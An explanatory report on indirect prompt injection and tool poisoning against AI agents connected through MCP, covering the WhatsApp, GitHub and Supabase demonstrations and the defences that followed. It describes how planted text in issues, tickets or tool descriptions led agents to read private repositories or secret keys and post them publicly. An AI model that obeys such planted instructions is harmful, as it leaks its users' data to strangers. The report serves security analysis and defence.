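# AI agents manipulated into misusing their tools through MCP: the reported cases, 2025 to 2026

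## How MCP connects an agent to tools, and how planted text can misdirect it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software that performs an action, such as searching a mailbox, running a database query or opening a file, and returns the result, usually as text. The model only produces text, and a program around it turns some of that text into actions.

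The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 so that developers would no longer have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a service. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools for one service, such as reading GitHub issues or running database queries. Despite the name, MCP servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. An MCP client is the application that runs the agent and calls the servers, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement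 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a developer has connected an agent to the company's bug tracker and asks which of this week's reports are urgent. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tool calls, defines the messages that follow. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The client gives the model this list along with the developer's question. The model picks a tool and writes a call requesting all reports since Monday. The client sends the call to the server, which fetches and returns the reports, and the client adds their text to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and either writes another call or answers. A long task can take dozens of these rounds after a single typed request.

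The bug tracker also has to check whose reports the agent may read. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that reaches a protected server over the web acts on the user's behalf and sends an access token with every request. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, typically a key that the user has saved in a settings file. Either way, the service treats the agent's call as the user's own, and the permissions of the token or key limit what the agent can access. Those permissions are often broad. GitHub's server, for instance, gives the agent access to every repository that the user's token can open, according to the catalogue *mcp-security-workshop* (2026).

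### Why planted text works

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) bars each server from reading the whole conversation or looking into another server; only the application holds the full history. But the application also merges what the servers return, so the model receives the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot "reliably distinguish" the importance of instructions by their origin. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they will also follow a stranger's instructions.

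Suppose an outsider wrote one of this week's bug reports and included a paragraph addressed to the agent. The server returns the report unchanged, the client adds it to the conversation, and the model may act on the paragraph as though the developer had typed it. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads while working. Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the form's text to the database separately from the command, but there is no equally reliable way to mark text as data for a language model.

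The attack does not succeed every time. Models vary from run to run, and a warning in the agent's own instructions can lower the odds. Willison objects that an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, and that a filter which stops 95% of attacks counts as a failure in web security, because attackers try again. Instructions can also be planted outside ordinary results. In July 2025 the security company CyberArk injected them through error messages, log notices and file descriptions, according to *mcp-security-workshop*. Error messages are an awkward case because the specification advises clients to show them to the model so that it can correct its mistakes.

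### The confused deputy

Suppose the planted paragraph contains an instruction to look up the customer list and post it as a comment under the bug report, where the outsider can read it. The agent reads the report, opens the customer list and writes the comment. The developer has permission to do each of these things, so the server finds a valid token every time and allows the call. Checking each call separately misses the theft because it doesn't examine how the calls combine or whether an outsider chose them.

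Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using legitimate powers that they themselves lack. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that directory specified it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because anyone who can get it to read their text can try. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the abuse of an agent's legitimate tools under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

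The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a server that passes requests on to another company's service and can leak an access code because the user's browser still holds an earlier consent. Developers can prevent this with a proper consent screen for each client, but the screen doesn't stop planted text in a bug report from misdirecting an agent that already has consent.

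### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the three conditions that together let planted text steal data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence.
- It has a way to send data out.

A tool that sends email meets the last condition, but so does one that loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click, because the address can carry the stolen data. One tool may also meet several conditions at once. For example, a mailbox holds private data, and anyone can send messages to it.

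Willison found that vendors of finished AI products had usually responded to such reports by blocking the route by which data could leave. MCP makes this fix harder, since users combine tools from different sources and no vendor oversees the combination. A single server can also meet all three conditions, as GitHub's official server did in the May 2025 demonstration, in which a public issue exposed private repositories. In the Supabase database demonstration a few weeks later, a support ticket played the same role as the public issue.

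The trifecta covers data theft but not sabotage. If an agent can delete records or change settings, an attacker can use planted text to make it do damage, even when it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. Willison had treated this as a separate danger in April 2025, arguing that mixing tools that act for the user with untrusted input in effect lets attackers operate those tools.

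### Approval prompts

The usual safeguard is a dialog in the client that shows the next tool call and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. At best, the user notices a call prompted by planted text and refuses it before it does harm. The developer who asked about urgent bugs, for example, might well wonder why the agent is trying to open the customer list.

Many clients also offer an "always allow" button, which approves all later calls to a tool. A user who presses it for one harmless comment also approves every later comment, whatever it contains. The user consents before the planted text arrives, so nobody reviews the calls that the text triggers. People understandably press the button because a task of forty calls otherwise interrupts them forty times. According to *mcp-security-workshop*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described in April 2025 how a malicious server could deliberately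 trigger approval requests until the user gives in.

Even a user who reviews every call sees only one at a time, and a request to read a file looks much like any other. Often only the inputs of the last call, which sends the data out, reveal the attack. Clients have not always displayed these inputs. In tests for Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Cursor's dialog left out part of the input, including a private key that the call was about to send out.

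### Tool poisoning, and the WhatsApp demonstration

That test used a different attack, which the security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning. In this attack, a malicious MCP server hides instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads in full and the user seldom sees. Invariant classes it as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The user has to install the malicious server first, so vetting servers helps prevent the attack. A client that warns the user when a tool description changes also helps. Neither defence helps against instructions planted in a bug report that a legitimate server delivers.

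Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes both attacks on nearly the same set-up. On 7 April 2025 its researchers connected Cursor to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server first offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. The new description led the agent to send the user's chat history to a stranger through the WhatsApp server's sending tool. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool. An approval dialog appeared, but the stolen text was out of view to the right of a short greeting.

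Two days later the researchers added a version without the malicious server. An ordinary WhatsApp message carried the instructions, the agent read it while listing recent chats, and the user's contacts leaked. This version took more work because the researchers had to fit their text to the format of the tool's results. They also suspected that models give less weight to results than to tool descriptions, perhaps because of their training. Invariant sells protection against such attacks, so it had reason to publish a striking example, but it also published the set-up in enough detail for others to check. The GitHub and Supabase demonstrations also relied on planted text rather than a malicious server.

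### What the specification of July 2026 requires

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. It uses "MUST" for what an implementation has to do to conform, and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer may set aside for good reason. The rules relevant to planted text are grouped below under these two terms.

| Duty | Falls on | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Use the protocol's authorization scheme | Client and server | Optional |
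| Reject access tokens meant for another service | Server that uses the scheme | Must |
| Control access and sanitise outputs | Server | Must |
| Let a human refuse tool calls | Client | Should |
| Show a call's inputs before sending it | Client | Should |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Should |
| Check results before the model reads them | Client | Should |
| Request only the permissions that the task needs | Client that uses the scheme | Should |

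The specification does not define the duty to sanitise outputs, which looks like the strongest protection against planted text. A server can strip out control characters, but it has no comparable way to remove an instruction written in ordinary English. A bug tracker that deleted every instruction from its bug reports would also be of little use.

Least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task needs, is recommended, but an agent can still receive more. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, if a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client falls back to requesting every permission the server lists. These rules do not cover servers on the user's own machine, where the key in the settings file carries whatever access the user gave it.

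The overview page that the Model Context Protocol project drafted for this revision in June 2026 has firmer wording on consent. Hosts, the applications that run agents, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But under the page's own rule, "must" is binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The project also acknowledges on the page that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". In April 2025, Willison had advised developers to treat the recommendations on human approval as requirements. Fifteen months later, the revision repeated the passage he had quoted, with every "should" unchanged.

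Nothing in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deals with planted instructions. The revision removes sessions, so that each request stands alone and large services can spread the load, and it tightens the handling of logins. One new mechanism could help indirectly, because it lets a server interrupt a call and return a question for the user. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at Supabase, said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that the company's tools could use it to ask the user to confirm a query that would delete data. That check would guard against deletion, but a theft made up of ordinary reads would not obviously trigger it.

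Some practitioners think the revision leaves more to developers than before. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the strings that now replace sessions are worth stealing, because planted text can get an agent to reveal them. The risk is real for servers that accept such a string as proof of identity. The Model Context Protocol security guide forbids this, so a stolen string is useless against a server that follows the guide. It is unclear how many servers do. Kale cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services open to the public internet in April 2026.

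### Three grades of evidence

Reports of these attacks rest on evidence of very different strength. In a demonstration, researchers attack their own accounts and data. This proves that the attack can work against a particular product in a particular configuration, but the researchers choose that configuration, and one success does not show how often the attack would work. In a field test, researchers use a harmless payload to attack agents belonging to real organisations. This also shows that people use agents in a vulnerable way. In an attack in the wild, someone who means to do harm attacks a real victim.

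The literature often blurs these grades. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists the Supabase leak among "real-world incidents", although researchers staged it on their own data. But a lack of known victims doesn't prove safety, because a successful theft of this kind leaves a log of valid calls under a valid user's name, which an organisation could overlook for a long time.

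## May 2025: a public GitHub issue exposes private repositories

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories, project folders that record every change. A repository can be public or private. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request with its own discussion thread) on a public repository, or propose a change through a pull request, which the owner merges or rejects. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent use its user's token to read and write issues and pull requests.

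Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner published on 26 May, describes how they used a single issue to make such an agent act against its user. They demonstrated the attack on an account they had set up themselves.

### The demonstration

The account, ukend0464, had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal projects and details about the supposed owner. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's server. Claude Desktop was running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time.

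Then they played the attacker and opened an issue on the Pac-Man repository, worded as a friendly suggestion. In it they praised the project, regretted that its author was so little known, and asked for a chapter about the author in the README, the file that introduces a repository to visitors. They asked for the chapter to draw on the author's other repositories and to list them. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the request for a list the key to the attack, because the server could also open the private repositories.

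The researchers, acting as the user, asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes the request as checking and fixing the issues. The difference matters a little, because an agent told to fix issues has some reason to treat a new README chapter as part of the job. In both accounts, the user asked for nothing from the private repositories.

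The agent went through the list of issues until it reached the planted one. It read the private repositories, wrote what it found into the new chapter and submitted the chapter as a pull request on the Pac-Man repository. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, including "Jupiter Star", and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Rejecting the pull request would not have kept this information private, because everyone can see a pull request on a public repository even if the owner never merges it, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out.

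Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has chosen "always allow" or approves calls without reading them. Invariant argued that many users do one or the other.

Invariant calls this pattern a toxic agent flow, a harmful sequence of tool calls that indirect prompt injection triggers. It wrote that its automated analyser had found the flow "in the wild", meaning in a product people were using, but it did not report that any criminal had used the flow.

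Invariant Labs published the full transcript of one successful run, but not the number of attempts or the success rate. It claimed that the problem affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. The server would have delivered the planted text to any agent that listed the issues, but the run shows only that Claude 4 Opus obeyed it once, not whether another model would have. Invariant also said that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, without naming the detectors or giving figures.

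Some later accounts get the case wrong. Docker includes it in *MCP Horror Stories*, a series it describes as covering "real incidents" in which hackers broke into actual companies, but no company lost anything in this case. Descriptions of a planted file or stolen tokens are also wrong. The instructions were in an issue, and the README was only where the agent was supposed to write. The attacker never held the user's token.

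### Bad architecture or a careless token

Invariant opened its post by announcing a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but later wrote that the server's code had no flaw, that the problem was "architectural", and that GitHub alone could not fix it with server patches. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, since every call the server received was valid.

Developers discussing the post on the forum Hacker News, under the title *GitHub MCP exploited*, objected that the researchers had given an agent access to an entire account and then shown that someone could persuade it to use that access. One commenter asked why anybody would call that an exploit. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that give access only to the repositories their owner selects. With a token for the Pac-Man repository alone, the agent would have read the planted issue, tried to open the private repositories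 and failed.

Beurer-Kellner agreed in the discussion that broad tokens were one of the issues, but wrote that people want general agents they do not have to unlock repository by repository, so they grant broad access and trust the model. Other commenters supported him. One imagined a user who faces GitHub's twenty to thirty separate permissions, gives up, and creates an old-style token that never expires and gives access to everything. Another replied that he had done this and that it worried him constantly. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, which examines the server for use in the British government, likewise warns of "Scope Creep" in the access users grant.

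The critics are right about this demonstration, since a narrow token would have stopped the leak with no new technology. But a narrow token would not protect a user whose task needs both a public and a private repository, and planted text could still make the agent misuse whatever the token covers, for instance by proposing a harmful change to the game. Both sides' arguments fit Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

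Invariant's claim about patches is harder to accept in full. A Hacker News commenter suggested that the server could ask for confirmation whenever a model tries to write to a public repository. This server-side change would have shown the user the pull request before anyone else saw it, though it would still have depended on the user reading it. GitHub could make the attack harder, but no patch would enable the server to tell a planted request from a genuine one.

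In January 2026, GitHub (2026) began hiding the server's tools that a user's classic token does not permit. This change does not separate private repositories from public ones. The server's June 2026 README lists the same permission for reading a file as for opening a pull request, so a classic token that allows one allows the other.

### One repository per session

Invariant's remedy was a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program between the client and the server monitors the tool calls and raises a violation if a call names a different repository or owner from an earlier call. In the demonstration, the agent's first call named the Pac-Man repository, so its first attempt to read a private one would have broken the rule.

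The user does not have to choose a repository in advance, as they would with a narrow token. The token can remain broad because the agent is limited to the first repository it touches in each session. This limit makes work across repositories harder. A developer who wants an agent to fix a shared library and then update the application that uses it would have to split the job into two sessions and carry the findings across by hand.

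The rule also does not limit what planted text can do inside a single repository. The version Invariant printed compares calls by their separate repository and owner inputs, but the server's repository search tool takes only a search query, according to GitHub. Unless the complete policy handles searches separately, an agent could look up the names of private repositories, which were part of the original leak, and post them without breaking the rule.

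Invariant's post recommends the company's own products, Guardrails and MCP-scan, for enforcement and closes with an invitation to customers. DevClass noted that such tools are not a complete fix either. The idea does not depend on these products, though. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter with no evident stake proposed a looser version based on the lethal trifecta, under which an agent that has read a stranger's text would lose the ability to send data out as soon as it accesses anything private. This would not restrict cross-repository work until untrusted text enters the session. The commenter added that MCP did not seem to provide a way to enforce it.

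### What GitHub changed in 2025

No direct reply from GitHub to Invariant is publicly known, and a search reported in Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, written by the developer of a logging tool for agents, found none. The same piece reports that a member of the public posted a reproduction of the attack to the server's issue tracker in August 2025, and that the issue went stale without an official answer. The attack never received a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw, which is consistent with Invariant's view that the code contained no bug.

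GitHub did add general safeguards against prompt injection. In August 2025 it began scanning the inputs of all tool calls to public repositories through its remote server, which GitHub hosts. The server blocks any call that contains an exposed secret, meaning a token, key or other credential, unless the user deliberately bypasses the block. The scan would have let the original pull request through, because a salary, a relocation plan and the name of a repository are not secrets in this sense. It would have helped if the private repositories had contained, say, a recognisable access key. GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that the feature will not stop leaks of non-secret data.

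In May 2026 GitHub (2026) released a similarly named feature with a different purpose, a set of scanning tools that help developers find secrets in their code. The tools are for repositories with GitHub's paid Secret Protection. They also look for credentials, so they would not have caught the salary either.

In December 2025 GitHub turned on sanitisation by default. Before text from an issue or pull request reaches the model, the server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and certain hidden text in code blocks. Attackers can use these to give the model instructions that a person viewing the web page does not see. The filter would have passed on the Invariant researchers' instructions unchanged, because they were in plain, visible English in the body of the issue, as the copy Willison reproduced shows.

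In *Invisible character filtering*, the proposal on the server's issue tracker, SamMorrowDrums wrote that the filter "doesn't prevent such attacks". Its purpose was to make every attempt visible, so that a user who checks the agent's actions can see why it is behaving oddly. That aim is sensible but modest, and it again depends on the user checking. GitHub promised more in its announcement, where it presented the filter as protection "against prompt injection attacks".

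Read-only mode, an older and less selective setting, works better against the original attack. It gives the agent no tools that change anything, so the agent could not have opened the pull request. But it would also have stopped the agent from fixing bugs, and data could still leak through any other connected server that can send it out.

### Lockdown mode

The December release also introduced lockdown mode, which comes closest to addressing the cause of the May attack. When a user turns it on, the server withholds text in a public repository if its author lacks push access, the right to change the repository's code directly. In May 2025 DevClass had already described a proposal for such a filter, posted on the issue tracker, and called it "interesting but crude" because it would also remove many useful contributions.

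An outsider posted the planted issue, so lockdown mode should have hidden it, but only if the agent used a tool that the mode covers. GitHub lists the covered tools in the README, and the list did not change between December 2025 and June 2026.

| What the agent reads in a public repository | Documented effect on outsiders' text |
|---|---|
| A single issue or pull request | Error instead of the text |
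| Comments and sub-issues | Filtered out |
| Reviews and review comments | Filtered out |
| A list of issues, or a search for issues | Not among the covered tools |
| The changed files in a pull request | Not among the covered tools |

The agent in the demonstration found the planted text while going through the list of issues, and Herkos reports that the listing tool returns the full body of each issue. If the README is correct, lockdown mode does not block the first step of the original attack. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* describes the mode more broadly, saying it ensures that the server shows only content from users with push access. If that is accurate, the README's list is incomplete and the attack fails. Because the two documents disagree, a maintainer would do well to test the listing tool before relying on the mode.

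Full coverage would also interfere with legitimate work. The user in the demonstration wanted to know what was in the public issues, and outsiders write most of the issues on a popular project. In its guide to Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents automatically on repositories, GitHub says maintainers can turn lockdown off for jobs such as sorting incoming issues and detecting spam, provided that the workflow has other safety controls. An agent doing these jobs is certain to read strangers' text.

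### Flaws and fixes in 2026

Lockdown mode depends on the server correctly checking whether an author has push access. During 2026, this check failed in several ways.

The first fault made lockdown mode too strict. dsyme, in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, reported that with the tokens common in automated jobs, the server blocked everything in public repositories, including text by trusted collaborators. Those tokens lacked permission to list a repository's collaborators, but GitHub's API returned an empty list instead of an error, so the server treated every author as untrusted. In April, kerobbi (2026), in *Fix lockdown mode permission check*, proposed looking up each author's permission individually, which was supposed to work with any valid token.

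The security company Aikido describes the opposite problem with the old check, saying that malicious users could have got past the filter. It rates the risk as high and lists version 1.0.3 as the fix. Its entry contains no worked example of a bypass, and its range of affected versions starts at 0.0.1, long before lockdown mode existed. Aikido's stronger claim may be correct, but there is less evidence for it than for the account in the bug report and the proposed fix, which both describe a check that blocked too much.

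The second fault did risk letting planted text through. It is numbered CVE-2026-48529, which OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) dates to 26 June. When one copy of the server handled several users over the web, it kept the credentials of whoever had connected first and used them for everybody's lockdown checks. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could misjudge an author's access and pass an outsider's text to the model, and if the first user's token expired, the checks failed for all users until someone restarted the server. The advisory rates the severity as medium, 6.0 out of 10. Its proof shows two users sharing one set of credentials, not a completed theft. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* lists versions from 0.22.0 as affected and 1.1.2 as the first fixed version.

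A test of only two issues in August 2026 suggests that lockdown mode was still awkward to use. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a developer switched it on and requested two issues from the GitHub server's own repository, where the developer was not a collaborator. The server refused an issue by an outsider, as intended. It also refused one whose author should have had push access, because the developer's token was not allowed to look up the author's permission. Under the April proposal, that lookup was supposed to work with any token. The error at least kept text out rather than letting it in, but a developer who wants an agent to read other people's projects safely may find that lockdown mode returns almost nothing.

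### Tracking where the data came from

GitHub's newer work moves the decision to allow or block an agent's next step out of the server, roughly where Invariant had said it belonged. Under information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and a separate program uses the labels to make that decision. GitHub's server now includes a package that defines such labels for lists of issues and other data. According to the package's documentation on pkg.go.dev, the index of packages for the programming language Go, a separate service handles enforcement.

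GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, has put half of this into practice for Agentic Workflows. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how a maintainer can restrict an agent to named repositories and set a minimum level of trust for what it reads. The scheme is less rigid than lockdown mode because a maintainer can let an outsider's issue through by adding a label or, if the workflow allows it, a thumbs-up. In the May 2025 attack, restricting the agent to the Pac-Man repository would have kept it away from the private ones, much as a narrow token would have. The trust level would have hidden the planted issue until a maintainer endorsed it, but a hurried maintainer might well have endorsed it because it praised the project.

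The system did not yet protect confidentiality. It tracked data from private repositories but did not stop an agent from publishing it elsewhere, and GitHub Next stated that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed such a leak from Agentic Workflows, again through a public issue. mcp.directory's *GitLost* describes the case.

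## Mid-2025: a support ticket exposes a Supabase database

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, along with logins, file storage and other services. The databases run on Postgres, a widely used open-source system that takes commands in the query language SQL. Supabase's MCP server lets an agent run SQL commands, so a developer can ask in plain English for a new table or a list of customers.

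About six weeks after the GitHub demonstration, the security company General Analysis showed how a customer's support message could turn this server against the developer using it. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a system they had set up themselves. Willison (2025) described their post on 6 July 2025 in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A Supabase engineer and two leaders of General Analysis took part in a long Hacker News discussion that followed on 8 July under the same headline, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025).

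### The demonstration

The setup imitated a company's customer support system. *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, by Tansive, which develops a tool for controlling agents, describes two tables that held the tickets and their messages. A third table, `integration_tokens`, held secret keys that customers should never see.

The attacker posed as a customer and filed a ticket. It contained an ordinary question for the company's support bot and a block of instructions for the Claude model running in Cursor, with a note telling the bot not to respond to the block. The instructions told Claude to read the table of keys and post its contents in the same ticket.

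The text did nothing until a developer opened Cursor and asked for the latest open ticket. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The agent queried the support tables through Supabase's server and received the planted message along with the rest of the ticket.
2. It ran a second query, which read the keys from `integration_tokens`.
3. It inserted a new row containing the keys into the table of support messages.
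4. The support system showed the row as a reply on the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

In Tansive's account, the attacker could then delete the reply. As with GitHub's server, a single MCP server supplied the whole lethal trifecta.

The researchers had a small advantage over a real outsider because they knew the name of the table they wanted. An attacker without the name could try to make the agent first use the Supabase server's tool that lists all tables. The demonstration leaked one table, not the "entire SQL database" in the headline, but the agent could have read the whole database.

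Some developers on Hacker News doubted that anyone would read live support tickets through a code editor. Others gave plausible reasons, such as finding the most common complaints or the angriest customers. One commenter pointed out that the attack does not require tickets, because a shipping address can carry instructions just as well. Almost any query on a live database may therefore return text written by a stranger.

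### Row-level security and the service_role account

Supabase and General Analysis appeared to contradict each other about row-level security, a database feature that controls which rows of a table each account can see or change. Cockroach Labs, whose database has the feature, gives the example of patient records visible only to the medical staff involved in a patient's care. In a support system, a policy might let customers read only the tickets they filed. The database applies the policy to every query, so customers still can't see each other's tickets if a programmer forgets to filter the results.

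Some software has to work across all customers, so Supabase provides an account called `service_role` that is exempt from the policies. General Analysis wrote that the agent in Cursor used this account and therefore bypassed all row-level security. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) that MCP does not bypass the protections and that they "remain fully enforced". It added that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case.

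Both descriptions are accurate. The database still enforced its policies against customers, so the attacker needed the agent to fetch the keys. But the agent queried the database as `service_role`, which is exempt from those policies, so they filtered nothing out of its queries. General Analysis gave developers the more useful warning, because anyone told that row-level security remains fully enforced could easily conclude that it limits what an agent can leak.

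Running the agent under the developer's own policies would help only if those policies denied the developer access to the keys. One Hacker News commenter proposed a stricter rule, under which an agent's permissions drop to those of the least privileged person whose text it has read. After opening the planted ticket, the agent could have read only what the customer who filed it could read. The rule would also prevent the agent from comparing tickets from different customers, which is much of the reason for asking an agent about tickets.

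A Supabase engineer explained on Hacker News that the server had broad access because many people use it to build applications and ask the model to create tables, which an ordinary customer account cannot do. The company was experimenting with a second server, based on the web interface PostgREST, that would respect row-level policies but could not change the database structure.

### From guardrails to separate databases

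Supabase had started work on the problem before General Analysis's post became widely known. The engineer wrote on 8 July that the company had made three changes "a few weeks ago". Its documentation now encouraged read-only mode, the server wrapped query results in a warning, and automated tests checked whether the attack still worked on models. On 6 July, Willison found that the configuration suggested in the documentation was already read-only and limited to one project (one application's database and services).

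The warning tells the model that the results contain untrusted data and that it must not follow any instructions in them. It appears before and after the data, and each result has boundary markers with a random identifier. An attacker cannot predict the identifier, so it is harder for them to fake the end of the data and make the text that follows look like it came from Supabase.

Supabase included less capable models in the tests, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, because it considered them easier to fool. The engineer reported that attacks had become significantly less likely to succeed and that the published ones had stopped working, but gave no rates. Tests like these cover only known wordings of an attack, and the engineer acknowledged that prompt injection remained unsolved even with added guardrails.

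Many developers on Hacker News were appalled that a database company was protecting data with a warning to the model. One wondered how to explain to a security team that the best available defence was to ask the model politely. Another asked how the warning would affect a database whose rows were supposed to contain instructions.

By September, Supabase had changed its main advice and was telling developers never to connect agents directly to production data, the live data of real users. They should instead use a development database (a separate copy for testing) or data with the personal details removed. In the section of its post headed "Where We Got It Wrong", Supabase listed earlier measures that had reduced the risk without eliminating it: the warnings, the tests on weaker models and an experiment with classifiers, which are models that try to spot dangerous content.

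That advice would have stopped the demonstrated attack, provided that the test database contained no working keys, but Supabase knew many of its customers would not follow it. The post's author described people who build and launch a product alone with an AI's help, have no security team and work directly on the production database. The author's first reaction was to dispute General Analysis's set-up, but they then accepted that people do work this way.

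Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. But an attacker who deleted the reply, as in Tansive's account, would leave little trace outside the query logs, which Supabase advises users to monitor.

### The disclosure dispute

Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before publishing it, so the company has time to fix it. Supabase's engineer complained on Hacker News that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages.

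A co-founder of General Analysis replied to the engineer that the problem was technically not the responsibility of Supabase's server. The co-founder wrote that it arose because untrusted data reached the model, models cannot tell data from instructions, and Cursor had too much access. This was a concession, since the company's headline had named Supabase. General Analysis's chief executive argued that Supabase's fixes would not work, because effective protection has to sit above the MCP server. Neither reply addressed the complaint about disclosure.

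Other participants disagreed about whether the reporting process mattered. One objected that Supabase accepted reports only through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, whose terms the commenter found burdensome. Another asked what a private report would have achieved when the remedy was more warnings to the model. Advance notice would probably have helped less here than with an ordinary bug, since Supabase had already changed the server and nobody had a complete fix. But it might have reduced readers' confusion about whether the published attack worked on the current version.

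General Analysis had a commercial interest in the subject, as Invariant had in the GitHub case. Its co-founder said that the company was working on guardrails for MCP, and it has published MCP Guard, a program it presents as protection against prompt injection. Its post recommended scanning data for suspicious patterns such as imperative verbs and fragments of SQL. Commenters ridiculed this advice, with some reason, because ordinary support messages are full of imperatives, such as "please reset my password".

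### What read-only mode leaves open

Read-only mode is a firmer safeguard than a warning because it does not depend on the model's judgement. The server runs the agent's SQL under a Postgres account that cannot write, so the database would have rejected the insert that displayed the keys. According to Supabase, the mode also disables eleven tools that make changes. One of them deploys edge functions, small programs that run on Supabase's servers and that an attacker could use as another way to send data out.

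In read-only mode, the agent can still read the planted ticket and the keys. Willison pointed out that the mode removes only one part of the trifecta, the route through database writes. Data can still leave the client by other routes, such as email or web images. A coding agent with permission to edit files could also write the keys into code that the developer later publishes. No setting on Supabase's server controls these routes, and a developer may add a new route months later without thinking of the database. Supabase called prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode. It advised users to keep manual approval on for every tool call and to check that no part of a call is off-screen.

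Read-only mode also blocks much of what people install the server to do. An agent that cannot create or alter tables is of limited help in building an application, so developers have a reason to turn the mode off, and they are most likely to do so while the application is still changing quickly.

### Separate contexts and CaMeL

The most substantial objection to Supabase's warnings came from a commenter in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, who compared them to cleaning up a stranger's code and then running it with full trust, an approach that had "never, ever worked". The commenter proposed dividing the job between two model contexts instead. A context is the text a model receives when it produces its next output, and one application can maintain several.

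The first context would contain the tickets and have no database tools. It would produce a short record in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and one of ten permitted categories. Ordinary program code would check each record and discard any that did not fit the format. Records that passed would go to the second context, which could run SQL but would never see the customer's words. A planted message might still get a ticket into the wrong category, but it could not pass on an instruction to read the keys.

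Another commenter objected that the protection fails as soon as the record includes free text, such as a customer's name, because a customer can choose a name that reads like a command. The second context's own queries may also return planted text. This commenter wanted the restriction placed between the model and the database, in the account's permissions. The first commenter answered that the code in the middle could reject records liberally and limit which tables a request can involve. They did not settle the question, but agreed that someone should build the system and let others attack it.

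The objection is valid for free text, so the design suits narrow jobs such as sorting tickets better than open-ended questions about what customers wrote. Tight account permissions help in either case. Cursor's users could not adopt the design themselves because, according to the commenter, Cursor put the tickets and the database tools in one context.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, takes the separation further. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a program. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the plan needs. The software that runs the plan records where each value came from and blocks tool calls that use untrusted values, unless a policy allows them.

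For the request in the demonstration, the privileged model would plan to fetch the latest ticket and show it. It would write this plan before the planted message arrived, and no step would read the table of keys. This is also close to what General Analysis's chief executive asked for, a label on every tool call showing whether the instruction came from the user or from data.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the extracted values are correct, so a planted message could still make the quarantined model misreport a ticket. Its policies can also be too loose. One commenter predicted that within three months every developer would have a rule allowing everything. Supabase recommended the design only to those who run the whole system, including the model, so the recommendation does not cover a developer using Cursor.

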